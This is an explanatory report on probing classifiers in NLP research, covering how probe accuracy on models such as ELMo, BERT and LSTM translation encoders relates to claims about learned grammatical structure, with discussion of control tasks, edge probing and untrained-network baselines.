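# Probing classifier accuracy as evidence of linguistic structure in neural networks

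## What is a probing classifier, and what could its accuracy show?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a known property of text from the internal vectors of a larger neural network. The larger network has already been trained, usually on a task such as guessing missing words, without labels for that property. When the probe predicts the property well on new text, researchers have usually inferred that the network learned the property by itself. Most of this work concerns whether a network trained only on raw text develops something like the grammatical categories of noun and verb, or subject and object.

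Researchers developed probing classifiers because neural networks are hard to interpret. Older language systems worked from features that linguists had designed, such as word classes and syntax trees, so an engineer could read the inputs. Neural networks replaced those features with a vector of several hundred numbers for each word, none of which has a predefined meaning. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey, Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to find out what the vectors contained. Researchers still use it. *LPASS* (2025) describes the method for large language models, with a simple classifier after each layer that predicts, for example, how many lines a piece of code has.

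### From sentence to score

A word token is one occurrence of a word in a text, and a word type is the word as a vocabulary entry. In *Contextual Word Representations* (2019), Noah Smith counts thirteen tokens but eleven types in the sentence "A word token is a word observed in a piece of text.", because "word" and lowercase "a" occur twice. The full stop counts as a token, and capital "A" as a separate type. Older methods gave each type a single vector. Probing research mainly concerns networks that give each token its own vector, or representation, which changes with the sentence around it.

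*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, one of two such networks that recur throughout this report. ELMo joins two language models. One reads left to right and predicts the next word, and the other reads right to left and predicts the previous word. ELMo produces three vectors for every token. The first depends only on the word's letters, and the other two, which come from successive layers, depend on the whole sentence.

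BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a Transformer, a network in which each position can draw directly on every other. Its main training task was to recover hidden words (15% of the tokens) from the words on both sides. The smaller version has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers at each layer, while the larger version has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers.

A probing experiment starts with labelled text. For English grammar this is usually the Penn Treebank, which includes about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Its annotators checked the part of speech of every word and marked the structure of every sentence. The experimenter runs each sentence through the network and stores the vector that a chosen layer produces for each word. This is simple with ELMo, which works on whole words, but BERT and its successors split some words into pieces, and the experimenter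 has to combine the vectors for those pieces. In *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* (2026), a study of English homophones, the language model GPT-2 split only one of the homophones, "capitol", into "cap" and "-itol", and the researchers averaged the two vectors.

Researchers then train the probe on pairs of stored vectors and correct labels. This training changes only the probe's weights and leaves the network frozen. Fine-tuning, the procedure behind BERT's own benchmark results, adjusts every weight in the network, so a good score after fine-tuning could reflect grammar that the network learned from the labels. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) worked on image networks and also insisted that training the probes leave the network unchanged. They compared their probes to thermometers at many points in a machine, which take readings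 without affecting what they measure.

Finally, the experimenter tests the probe on sentences it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of tokens that the probe labels correctly. In a typical set-up, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained on 39,832 Treebank sentences and reported accuracy on a separate portion. As Belinkov points out, the result depends on the network, the text it was trained on, the probe and the probe's labelled data. "ELMo's tagging accuracy" is therefore shorthand for the performance of all of these together.

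### Two tasks, two kinds of probe

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each token a tag from a fixed set, which has 45 tags in the Penn scheme. Dependency edge prediction identifies each token's head, the word it grammatically depends on. The example below and its tags come from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2019); the heads follow the usual dependency analysis.

| Position | Word | Part of speech | Head |
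|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There | EX (existential "there") | are (2) |
| 2 | are | VBP (present-tense verb) | none: root of the sentence |
| 3 | 70 | CD (number) | children (4) |
| 4 | children | NNS (plural noun) | are (2) |
| 5 | there | RB (adverb) | are (2) |

Apart from capitalization, the first and last words are the same type but have different tags, and only context distinguishes them. For the dependency task, the possible answers are the positions in the sentence, so longer sentences have more of them. Hewitt and Liang score each word's head independently, without requiring the answers to form a tree, and leave out the root.

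A linear probe for tagging has the form

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $h$ is the token's vector, $A$ is a matrix with one row of weights per tag, and $b$ holds one constant per tag. Each row multiplies the numbers in $h$ by its weights and adds up the results, which gives that tag a score. The softmax function turns the 45 scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The tag with the highest probability is the probe's answer.

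A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe with one hidden layer puts an extra step in between:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero (the formula leaves out the constants). Applying $g$ lets the probe respond to combinations of cues as well as to their sum. The MLP probe is also much bigger than a linear one. On ELMo's 1,024-number vectors, a linear tagging probe has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, has over a million.

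To predict dependency edges, a probe must score pairs of words. The nearest equivalent of a linear probe is a bilinear one, which scores word $j$ as the head of word $i$ with $h_j^{\top} A h_i$ and then applies softmax across the sentence.

Researchers disagree about whether probes should be linear. A linear probe detects only information that is easy to extract, and its training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum. But a network might store a useful property in a non-linear form that a linear probe would miss. Hewitt and Liang found almost no difference on tagging with ELMo (97.2% for the linear probe, 97.3% for the MLP), but on dependency edges the MLP reached 92.3% and the bilinear probe 89.0%. The 3.3-point gap might come from syntax that ELMo stores non-linearly, or from the MLP being a more capable probe.

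One pattern of errors is some evidence for the second possibility. The MLP probe tended to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the Treebank tags it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP picked up separate cues for plurals and names and combined them itself.

### Three claims from one figure

Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ELMo's first contextual layer and tagged 97.3% of the Treebank's test tokens correctly, close to the best purpose-built taggers. Because a linear classifier adds so little capacity, they called this a direct test of ELMo's representations. But Belinkov notes that papers took good probe performance to show a representation's "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining the terms. These terms cover at least three different claims.

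The weakest claim is that part of speech is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict it from the vectors. Held-out accuracy is the right kind of evidence for this claim if there is a baseline to compare it with. In a blog post on the control-task paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt writes that a probing experiment can test whether a specified family of functions, after specified training on a specified dataset, can use features of the representation to predict the property on held-out examples better than it could from a baseline representation. This hypothesis is much narrower than "ELMo knows parts of speech". The same qualifications apply to failures, since a low score may only mean that this probe, with this much data, did not find the property.

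A stronger claim is that the network organises its vectors by part of speech, so that noun uses of a word are already separate from verb uses before anyone trains a probe. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, because a probe may learn to separate the two even if the network does not group them that way. Supporting the claim requires measuring how much the probe itself contributes, for example with a control task, which replaces the real tags with arbitrary ones to test how much the probe can memorise. Another option is to examine the geometry of the vectors without training a classifier. *DirectProbe* (2021) does this by characterising all the decision boundaries that fit a labelled dataset. An ordinary probe finds only one of these boundaries, and which one it finds depends partly on the optimiser and the starting weights.

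Peters and colleagues also had some evidence of this kind. In older embeddings, which give each word type a single vector, the nearest neighbours of "play" were a mix of "playing", "player" and "football". In ELMo, the nearest neighbour of "play" in a baseball report was a sporting "play" from another sentence, and the nearest neighbour of a Broadway "play" was another theatrical one. These comparisons didn't use a probe, but there were only two ELMo examples.

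The strongest claim is that the network uses part of speech to perform its own task. Probe accuracy can't show this, because once the experimenter has stored the vectors, nothing connects the probe's predictions to the network's. A network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, for example, might carry part-of-speech information merely because it carries information about the words. Evidence of use has to come from intervention, which means changing the property inside the vectors and seeing whether the network's output changes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, under which a pattern of activations represents something for a task only if the system uses that information to perform the task.

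### Two correct tags for "walk"

A toy example shows how decodability and organisation can differ within a single accuracy figure. Suppose a layer represents each token with just two numbers, $w$ and $c$. The number $w$ is 1 if the word is "walk" and 0 otherwise, while $c$ is 1 if the network has registered a noun-like context, −1 if it has registered a verb-like context, and 0 if it has registered neither. Suppose also that "walk" is mostly a verb in the probe's training text. A linear probe might then learn a noun score of $2c$ and a verb score of $w$.

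In "The walk tired them", the network's vector for "walk" is (1, 1). The noun score is 2 and the verb score is 1, so the probe labels the word a noun. This label is correct because the vector carries information about the preceding article; the word's identity alone would have led to "verb".

Suppose that for "walk" in "They walk home", the network encodes nothing about the surrounding words, so the vector is (1, 0). The noun score is 0, the verb score is 1, and the probe outputs "verb". This is also correct, but the network supplied only the word's identity, and the probe learned from its labels that "walk" is usually a verb. Softmax gives the correct tag a probability of about 73% in both sentences, so the probe's confidence doesn't distinguish the two cases. More generally, a probe can combine signals unrelated to the property and use its training labels to memorise the rest, which Hewitt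 calls the "probe confounder problem".

In real text, a word's most frequent tag is usually correct. Jurafsky and Martin report that 86% of the word types in the *Wall Street Journal* corpus have only one tag. The ambiguous types are common words and make up 55% of the tokens, but most of them take one tag much more often than the others. A tagger that ignores context and gives every word its most frequent tag reaches 92.34% accuracy.

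If ELMo's test set is comparable to that one, word identity could account for 92 points of its 97.3% accuracy, and the dispute is over the other five. Some of the five may come from spelling, because ELMo builds its vectors from letters and an unfamiliar word ending in "-ly" is probably an adverb. The rest must come from context, which the probe can access only through the one vector it receives, so the score shows that ELMo's vectors carry information about the surrounding words. It doesn't show whether ELMo had already turned that information into something like a part of speech, or whether the vector only recorded that "the" came before "walk" and the probe computed the part of speech from that.

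### When the vectors preserve the sentence

The central problem with probe accuracy is that when a network's vectors lose nothing from the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang draw the same conclusion. Let $\varphi$ be the network, $x$ a sentence and $h = \varphi(x)$ its vector. If different sentences always receive different vectors, an inverse $\varphi^{-1}$ recovers each sentence from its vector. For any task $t$ that one could perform on the sentence, the function $t(\varphi^{-1}(h))$ then performs it on the vector. A flexible enough probe can approximate that function, and it can learn the approximation from enough labelled examples.

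The argument requires only that the network retained the information in its input. Hewitt compares the network to a camera. A second system can learn to label the objects in the camera's photographs, but nobody concludes from this that the camera learned to recognise objects.

Alain and Bengio had made the same point using information theory. Under the data-processing inequality, a later layer cannot contain more information about the correct label than the layer it was computed from. Yet their probes did better at deeper layers. On ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. They attributed this to the deeper layers putting the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Such a probe therefore measures how easily a classifier of its kind can use the information.

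Real experiments fall short of the limiting case. A tagging probe receives one word's vector, which need not preserve the whole sentence, and it trains on a finite treebank. The problem is therefore one of degree, and researchers have responded in opposite ways. One response is to keep the probe weak, so that it can do little more than read off what the vector already encodes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject this approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that if the aim is to measure how much information the vectors hold about a property, learning the task is the same as probing for the structure, and the experimenter should use the best probe available.

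## What did the early probing studies find, and how much did they claim?

Some of the earliest probing studies of whole networks looked at machine translation. Older translation systems had explicit components for phrases or syntax, while neural systems learn to turn one string of words directly into another without such components. According to Belinkov's survey, this difference motivated Shi, Padhi and Knight to write *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016). They trained classifiers on a translation network's hidden states to predict grammatical properties of its input, and asked what kind of syntactic information the network had learned and how much. Later researchers have cited them for the finding that such a network encodes full parses of the sentences it translates.

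### Word order from a vector that has none

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) studied properties more basic than syntax in sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. They compared two ways of making these embeddings. The simpler method averages the vectors of the sentence's words. The other uses an auto-encoder, in which one LSTM (a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word) compresses the sentence into a vector and a second tries to reproduce the sentence from it.

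The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer, trained on examples from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences. It had to predict how long a sentence was, whether a given word occurred in it, and which of two given words came first.

The word-order probe reached 91% accuracy with the largest auto-encoder and 70% with averaged word vectors, where guessing would give 50%. An average is the same whatever order the words come in, so the averaged vector cannot record which of two words came first. But the probe also received the vectors of the two words, and some English words usually precede others, which could explain how it beat chance.

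Adi and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the sentence vector and training the probe on the two word vectors alone. The score for averaged vectors fell by only about 3 points, while the score for the auto-encoder fell much further. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, the probe's score on averaged vectors dropped to chance. They concluded, "Clearly, the LSTM-ED model encodes word order," referring to the auto-encoder, and attributed most of the score for averaged vectors to general statistics of English.

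Another probe predicted sentence length by choosing among eight ranges, where always choosing the most common range would have been 20.1% accurate. With enough dimensions, the auto-encoder's vectors scored between 82% and 87%, but averaged vectors, surprisingly, also scored between 45% and 65%. Replacing every word with a random one barely reduced the averaged vectors' score, so the result did not depend on particular words. Adi and colleagues explained that the numbers in word vectors are centred roughly on zero, so averaging more of them tends to bring the average closer to zero. A probe can therefore decode sentence length from averaged vectors, even though the averaging procedure did not learn to represent it.

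### Morphology in translation networks

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained LSTM translation systems on TED talks and froze the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. They then trained an MLP probe with one hidden layer to predict each source word's part of speech or its full morphological tag, which adds details such as whether a noun is plural. Their Arabic data had 42 parts of speech and 1,969 morphological tags.

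On hand-annotated Arabic, the probe tagged 93.7% of parts of speech correctly using an Arabic-to-English encoder that built its word vectors from characters, and 80.3% using one that started from a single vector per word type. For full morphological tags, the two scores were 81.7% and 67.7%. Dedicated Arabic taggers had reached 95.1% on parts of speech and 84.1% on morphology. Belinkov and colleagues took the small gap between these results and the character-based scores as "indicating that NMT models learn quite good representations". They described the probe's performance as "a proxy to the quality of the extracted representations".

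Most of their findings, though, are comparisons between encoders. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew system, using characters improved part-of-speech accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words that the translation system had never seen in training. Part of the reason is that the Arabic definite article is a prefix, "Al-". If a vector preserves the spelling, a probe can learn from its own training labels that words starting with "Al-" carry a determiner. The comparison therefore shows that character-based encoders provide more useful evidence about morphology, but not whether the encoder had grouped the words by grammatical form or had only preserved their spelling.

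Belinkov and colleagues also probed the encoder layer by layer. Accuracy rose from the word vectors to the first LSTM layer, then fell at the second. Translation quality, however, improved with the second layer. In the word-based Arabic-to-Hebrew system, it added 1.11 points of BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. They suggested, with the hedge "Intuitively, it seems", that lower layers represent word structure and higher layers concentrate on meaning. These experiments measured only word structure, so the claim about meaning was a conjecture.

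The most puzzling result came from an auto-encoder trained to reproduce Arabic sentences. It did this almost perfectly, yet the probe tagged words less accurately from its word vectors than from those of the translation encoders. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that "a better translation model learns more informative representations", provided that it is translating and not just copying. "Informative" is a questionable word here, because the auto-encoder had evidently kept the information and may only have arranged it in a way that was harder for the probe to use.

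### Linear probes on ELMo and BERT

By 2019 researchers had turned to networks trained on raw text. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, probed six of them: three versions of ELMo, two sizes of BERT, and OpenAI's first GPT model, a Transformer that predicts each word from the words to its left. They used linear probes on seventeen English tasks. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word type a single vector.

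On part-of-speech tagging in the Penn Treebank, the original ELMo scored 97.3% and GloVe 90.5%. The gap was much wider on supertagging, which assigns each word a detailed syntactic category that nearly determines the parse of the sentence: ELMo scored 93.3% and GloVe 71.6%. On the ten scores with comparable results from earlier systems, the larger BERT averaged 85.1 and GloVe 59.9. The best earlier systems without pretraining averaged 83.4, so a linear classifier on frozen BERT vectors slightly outperformed, on average, models designed for each task.

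Liu and colleagues were the most explicit in this line of work about inferring encoding from accuracy. They wrote that if a simple model can predict a linguistic property from contextual word representations (CWRs) alone, "we can reasonably conclude that the CWR(s) encode this information".

They were more careful about interpreting failures. A linear probe on ELMo scored only 29.4 at detecting words that need correction in ungrammatical sentences. ELMo's vectors may have lacked the information "or any predictive correlates", or the probe may have been too weak to extract it. An MLP probe raised the score to 47.5, so the linear probe's limited capacity accounted for much of the failure. On another hard task, predicting the label three levels above a word in the syntax tree, the linear probe scored 67.5 and the MLP 78.8. A probe with its own small LSTM and slightly fewer weights than the MLP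 scored 85.0. It could combine the vectors of several words and learn from the labels how to use them.

If a failed probe shows at most that it found neither the property nor a correlate, then a successful one may have found only a correlate. Liu and colleagues' rule for positive results leaves out this qualification.

### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, ran the most thoroughly controlled of these experiments. They wanted to know what contextual vectors add to ordinary word vectors, and they needed a format for many kinds of linguistic annotation. They observed that most annotations label either one span of words or a relation between two spans. In "Mary pushed John", for instance, semantic role labelling marks Mary as the one who pushes and John as the one pushed. Each label, together with its one or two spans, is an "edge", which gives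 edge probing its name.

The experimenter gives the probe the spans, and the probe predicts only the label. It reduces each token's vector to 256 numbers, partly because the networks produce vectors of different sizes. It then combines the vectors inside each span into one, using weights that it learns in training. A two-layer MLP takes the resulting vector, or the two joined together if there are two spans, and gives each possible label a separate probability. The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

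The lexical baseline used the same probe on ELMo's context-free lowest layer. Tenney and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. The eight tasks gave ten sets of results because two of them had two datasets each.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Lexical baseline | Full ELMo | Gain |
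|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Word class | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 |
| Constituents | Type of phrase, such as verb phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 |
| Dependencies | Relation of a word to its head | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 |
| Entities | Type of name, such as organisation | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 |
| Semantic roles | Who does what to whom | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | Whether two phrases mean the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 |
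| Coreference (Winograd) | The same, for deliberately hard pronouns | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | Properties such as the pusher's awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | The same, on web text | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 |
| Relations | Real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 |

(Some gains differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded scores.)

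The size of a gain depends partly on how much room the baseline leaves for improvement. The gain on part of speech was only 6.3 points, but it removed 66% of the baseline's errors. The one-point gain on SPR2 may be noise, because the 95% confidence interval on each SPR2 score extends about one point either way.

The gains were largest on tasks close to syntax. The same pattern appears within semantic roles, although they seem to be an exception when taken together. ELMo gained 19.0 points on core roles, such as the doer of an action, which follow sentence structure closely, but 8.8 points on roles such as purpose and cause. Tenney and colleagues described the overall pattern as "suggesting that these embeddings encode syntax more so than higher-level semantics".

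Relation classification was an exception, because it should require semantic reasoning yet showed the largest gain. The researchers suspected that keywords were responsible, since a sentence containing "caused", for example, probably describes a cause and its effect. They gave the lexical baseline an unordered list of the words in the sentence, and this alone recovered more than 70% of ELMo's gain, so most of the gain required only information about which words were present, not how they were combined.

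### How much of the gain came from neighbouring words?

The lexical baseline removes the contribution of word identity, but it can't show whether the rest of the gain required a trained network or any long-range context. Tenney and colleagues added two more baselines to test these two possibilities.

To test the effect of training, they kept ELMo's lowest layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which preserve much of the information passing through them but contain nothing learned from training. The randomised ELMo still clearly beat the lexical baseline, consistent with Zhang and Bowman's 2018 report that randomised networks do surprisingly well on such tasks. The trained weights accounted for over 70% of full ELMo's improvement over that baseline, so a probe could obtain up to 30% of the improvement from untrained recurrent layers.

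To test the effect of distance, they removed ELMo's upper layers and gave the probe a convolution, which combines the lexical vectors of a word and those near it. The convolution closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo with one neighbour on each side, and 79% with two. With two, it also matched ELMo on constituents.

These percentages are compatible. When the probe used ELMo's vectors, most of the gain depended on ELMo's training, but a convolution trained on the probe's labels could recover most of the same gain from adjacent words. For that portion of the gain, we can't tell from the scores whether ELMo analysed the local syntax or passed on the neighbouring words in a form that suits the probe.

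Words that are farther apart provide better evidence for ELMo. On dependency labelling, the convolutions and the randomised network did well when a word was next to its head but worsened rapidly with distance. Full ELMo scored only 7 points lower on words with eight tokens between them than on adjacent words. Neither local context nor the network's architecture explains this, so pretraining must have taught ELMo to carry useful information across the sentence. The test was still easier than parsing, because the experimenters gave the probe each pair of connected words and it only had to label the relation.

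### Did researchers treat accuracy as proof?

The papers only partly support the view that early probing researchers naively took high accuracy as proof of linguistic structure until they learned otherwise from control tasks.

Some early probing studies used strong wording, including titles that refer to what networks "learn" and to their "linguistic knowledge". Conneau and colleagues (2018) wrote that if a tense classifier succeeds, "it means that the pre-trained encoder is storing readable tense information". But according to Belinkov's survey, they also compared their probes with a majority baseline, an untrained network and an estimate of human performance. Adi and colleagues used the word "Clearly", but they had just removed the sentence vector and found that the score fell.

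Early probing researchers made more restrained claims in their abstracts than the history suggests. Tenney and colleagues credited the networks with "strong representations for syntactic phenomena", but in the same sentence reported small improvements on semantic tasks over a non-contextual baseline. They presented their conclusions as "evidence suggesting" trends. Liu and colleagues reported the failures of their linear probes in the abstract, as well as the successes. Adi and colleagues warned that their tasks captured surface features and did not measure syntactic or semantic generalisation. Hewitt and Liang, whose control tasks raised the most doubt about this literature, noted that probing papers tend to acknowledge the uncertainty about what a probe's success means.

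Adi and colleagues started from the premise that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from a vector, then the vector does not encode that property, or at least not in a useful way. This premise doesn't imply that a property is encoded whenever a classifier succeeds, but they do infer encoding from good scores when they summarize their findings.

These studies had no control task or other measure of how much the probe itself learned. Their baselines gave the probe different vectors, either without context or from untrained networks, but did not change the labels.

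While designing their word-content task, in which a probe had to say whether a given word occurred in a sentence, Adi and colleagues found that classifiers could ignore the sentence and memorise which words usually went with "yes" and which with "no". Drawing the absent words at random from the whole corpus encouraged this, so they instead chose absent words that were present in other examples. They treated memorisation as a flaw to remove from one task, and Hewitt and Liang later measured it.

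Belinkov also criticises the early work for largely assuming that a network uses the information a probe finds. This criticism is fairer than the charge of ignoring baselines. For example, a title about what translation models learn about morphology suggests that this knowledge helps them translate.

### Comparisons between networks and layers

"ELMo encodes part of speech" is an absolute claim, so it needs a standard for how high a probe's score must be. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. He concludes that absolute claims about the quality of representations are hard to make, and that comparative claims are more defensible, given good controls. A comparison uses the same type of probe and the same labelled data for both representations, so some of the probe's own contribution to the scores should cancel out.

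The probe's own contribution to accuracy may not cancel completely when two sets of representations are compared. Liu and colleagues fed their linear probe 300 numbers per word from GloVe and 1,024 from ELMo, so the probe had over three times as many weights with ELMo. This difference is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap on supertagging, but it could affect a gap of one or two points.

The ranking of ELMo and GPT shows how much the probing method can matter. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe on the best single layer and found GPT well behind the original ELMo, with averages of 75.0 and 81.6. Tenney and colleagues, who used different tasks and a different probing method, found the two level at 84.4. The original version of their paper had put ELMo ahead, when the probe received GPT's top layer joined to its word embeddings. When they gave the probe a weighted mixture of all GPT's layers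 instead, ELMo's lead disappeared.

Liu and colleagues took GPT's low scores as confirmation that a network needs context from both directions. GPT was the only one of the six networks that worked strictly from left to right, but it was also the only one trained on lowercased text. They acknowledged that this would hurt it on tasks such as recognising names, and they had said at the outset that they could not control for all the differences between the networks.

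Comparisons between layers of a single network avoid most of these problems, because the layers share their training text and often produce vectors of the same size. Liu and colleagues found that the first layer transferred best to their tasks in LSTM networks, and the middle layers did in Transformers. Later in 2019, researchers used layer comparisons to describe BERT as a pipeline that runs from parts of speech up to meaning. But a fall in accuracy from one layer to the next, like the one Belinkov and colleagues found in translation encoders, need not mean that the network discarded the information.

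## How well does a probe do on a network that was never trained?

If a probe tags words accurately from the vectors of an untrained network, its accuracy cannot come from grammar the network learned. To measure how accurate such a probe can be, researchers leave the weights of the architecture they are studying at random values and train a probe on the resulting vectors in the usual way. This random-representation baseline often scores well above a probe that receives only word identities, because even random weights carry information from one word to the next.

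A simple recurrent network shows how. It computes the vector for word $i$ as

$$h_i = g(W e_i + U h_{i-1})$$

where $e_i$ is the word's own vector, $h_{i-1}$ is the network's output for the previous word, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, and $g$ is a fixed non-linear function. (An LSTM adds steps that control how much of the past it keeps.) In "the walk", the vector for "walk" therefore depends partly on "the". With random $W$ and $U$ the mixture means nothing in itself, but the network produces the same mixture every time a sentence begins with "The walk", and a different one for "They walk". Given enough labelled examples, a probe can learn that the first vector belongs to a noun and the second to a verb. The network has preserved the two words, and the probe has learned the grammar from its labels.

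Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that random weights preserve the differences between texts in decoder-only Transformers, the GPT type, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. If the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, then with probability one any two different texts produce different vectors at their last token. Training by gradient descent preserves this property. A flexible enough probe with unlimited labels could therefore do equally well on a trained network and on the same network before training. Distinct vectors can still be very hard to decode, so with a real probe and a finite treebank the two scores usually differ. The difference reflects how much easier training has made the information to decode.

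### Four kinds of training, and none

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared training tasks, using an untrained LSTM as a control. Earlier comparisons had often confused the effect of the task with differences in text or architecture, so Zhang and Bowman trained closely matched LSTMs on text from the same source. The four tasks were translating English into German, language modelling, predicting the next sentence (skip-thought), and reproducing the input sentence. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, but the largest for translation had 5 million. Their best language model was bidirectional, like ELMo. All the untrained LSTM's parameters were random, including its word vectors.

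The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. From the vector for a single word, it predicted either the word's part of speech or its supertag in Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG). A CCG supertag specifies what a word combines with and what the combination produces. In "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "the" is NP/N, because it combines with a noun on its right to make a noun phrase. The supertag of "running" is (S\NP)/NP, because it combines with a noun phrase on its right ("the office") and then another on its left to make a sentence. The Penn Treebank tag for "running" is VBG, which identifies an "-ing" form but doesn't show that the verb takes an object. There are 1,327 supertags, compared with 45 parts of speech, and choosing the right one usually depends on more of the surrounding sentence.

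Zhang and Bowman also varied how much labelled data the probe received. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its first row is a baseline that assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

| | Part of speech, all data | 10% | 1% | Supertags, all data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
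| Best bidirectional language model | 97.0 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

(The untrained scores are for the first LSTM layer, from the better of two random initialisations.)

With all the labelled data, the untrained network was only about 3 points behind the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. On supertags, the language model beat the most-frequent-tag baseline by 21.5 points, and the untrained network beat it by 13.8, nearly two thirds as much. The randomised ELMo of Tenney and colleagues recovered a smaller share on their tasks.

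Some trained networks did worse than the untrained one. Every auto-encoder did worse on both tasks, which fits what Belinkov and colleagues found with their Arabic auto-encoder. The untrained LSTM also outscored a left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences, by 85.4% to 84.9% on supertags. The untrained LSTM had access to the words on both sides, and when the probe had plenty of labels, this helped about as much as the language model's training.

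### Memorising the neighbours

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering the neighbouring words from the untrained vectors and memorising which combinations went with which tags. Such memorisation needs many examples, so they trained the probe on fewer. With 1% of the data, or roughly ten thousand labelled words, part-of-speech accuracy fell by about 2 points for the language model and by 19 for the untrained network, which left the untrained network well below the most-frequent-tag baseline. Its supertag accuracy fell just below the baseline.

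Part of this collapse comes from the word vectors, before the networks add any context. With 1% of the data, a probe on the language model's context-free word vectors tagged 89.7% of parts of speech correctly, while a probe on random word vectors tagged at most 79.5%. This difference is about half of the 20-point gap at 1%. Trained vectors are similar for similar words, so a probe that has seen "dog" labelled as a noun can make a good guess about "cat". Random vectors lack this similarity. A probe on the untrained LSTM layer scored 5 points lower than one on the random word vectors that the layer took as input, because with so few examples the extra context was mostly noise to the probe.

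Zhang and Bowman also tested the memorisation hypothesis directly. They trained a new probe to identify a word from the vector for another word a fixed distance away, choosing from about a thousand moderately common words. Given the vector for "NLP" in "I love NLP", for example, a probe for the word two places back should output "I". Probes did better at this task on the untrained networks than on any trained one.

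They base their defence of probing on this result. If tagging accuracy depended only on how well a probe could recover the neighbouring words, the untrained network should also have been the best at tagging, but it was clearly worse than the bidirectional language models and the translation encoders. Zhang and Bowman conclude that trained encoders "genuinely capture substantial syntactic features, beyond mere word identity". Later papers cite the study mostly for the untrained network's high scores. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), for example, takes such scores to confirm that accuracy alone does not reflect what a representation encodes. But Zhang and Bowman thought that their best networks had learned representations resembling parts of speech and supertags, and the comparison at 1% supports them.

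The results from the untrained network are stronger evidence against a claim about layers. Belinkov and colleagues had suggested that tagging accuracy fell from the first to the second layer of a translation encoder because higher layers mainly represent meaning. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in their untrained LSTM, where accuracy fell from 93.8% at the first layer to about 90.5% at the second, so training cannot have caused that drop. Probes also identified a word's immediate neighbours better from the LSTM's first layer, but tended to identify more distant words better from the second. A second recurrent layer mixes in more of the sentence, whatever its weights are, and tagging depends mostly on the word itself and those next to it.

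### Whole sentences through random weights

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, tested untrained encoders on ten tasks that have since become a standard test for sentence embeddings. The tasks cover surface properties such as sentence length, syntactic properties such as the sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree, and aspects of meaning such as the tense of the main verb. Unlike in Zhang and Bowman's experiment, only the encoders were untrained. They received pretrained word vectors, which already reflect a good deal about tense, number and word class.

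One encoder that Conneau and colleagues tested was a bidirectional LSTM that builds its sentence vector by taking the largest value in each dimension across all the words. A probe identified the main verb's tense with 89.2% accuracy when the encoder had random weights and 89.5% after it was trained on English-to-French translation. Translation training helped more with identifying whether the main verb's object was singular or plural, raising accuracy from 81.9% to 89.1%. Another version was trained on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Probe accuracy was lower for this version than for the untrained encoder on all ten probing tasks, even though they found that this training worked best for practical applications such as sentiment classification.

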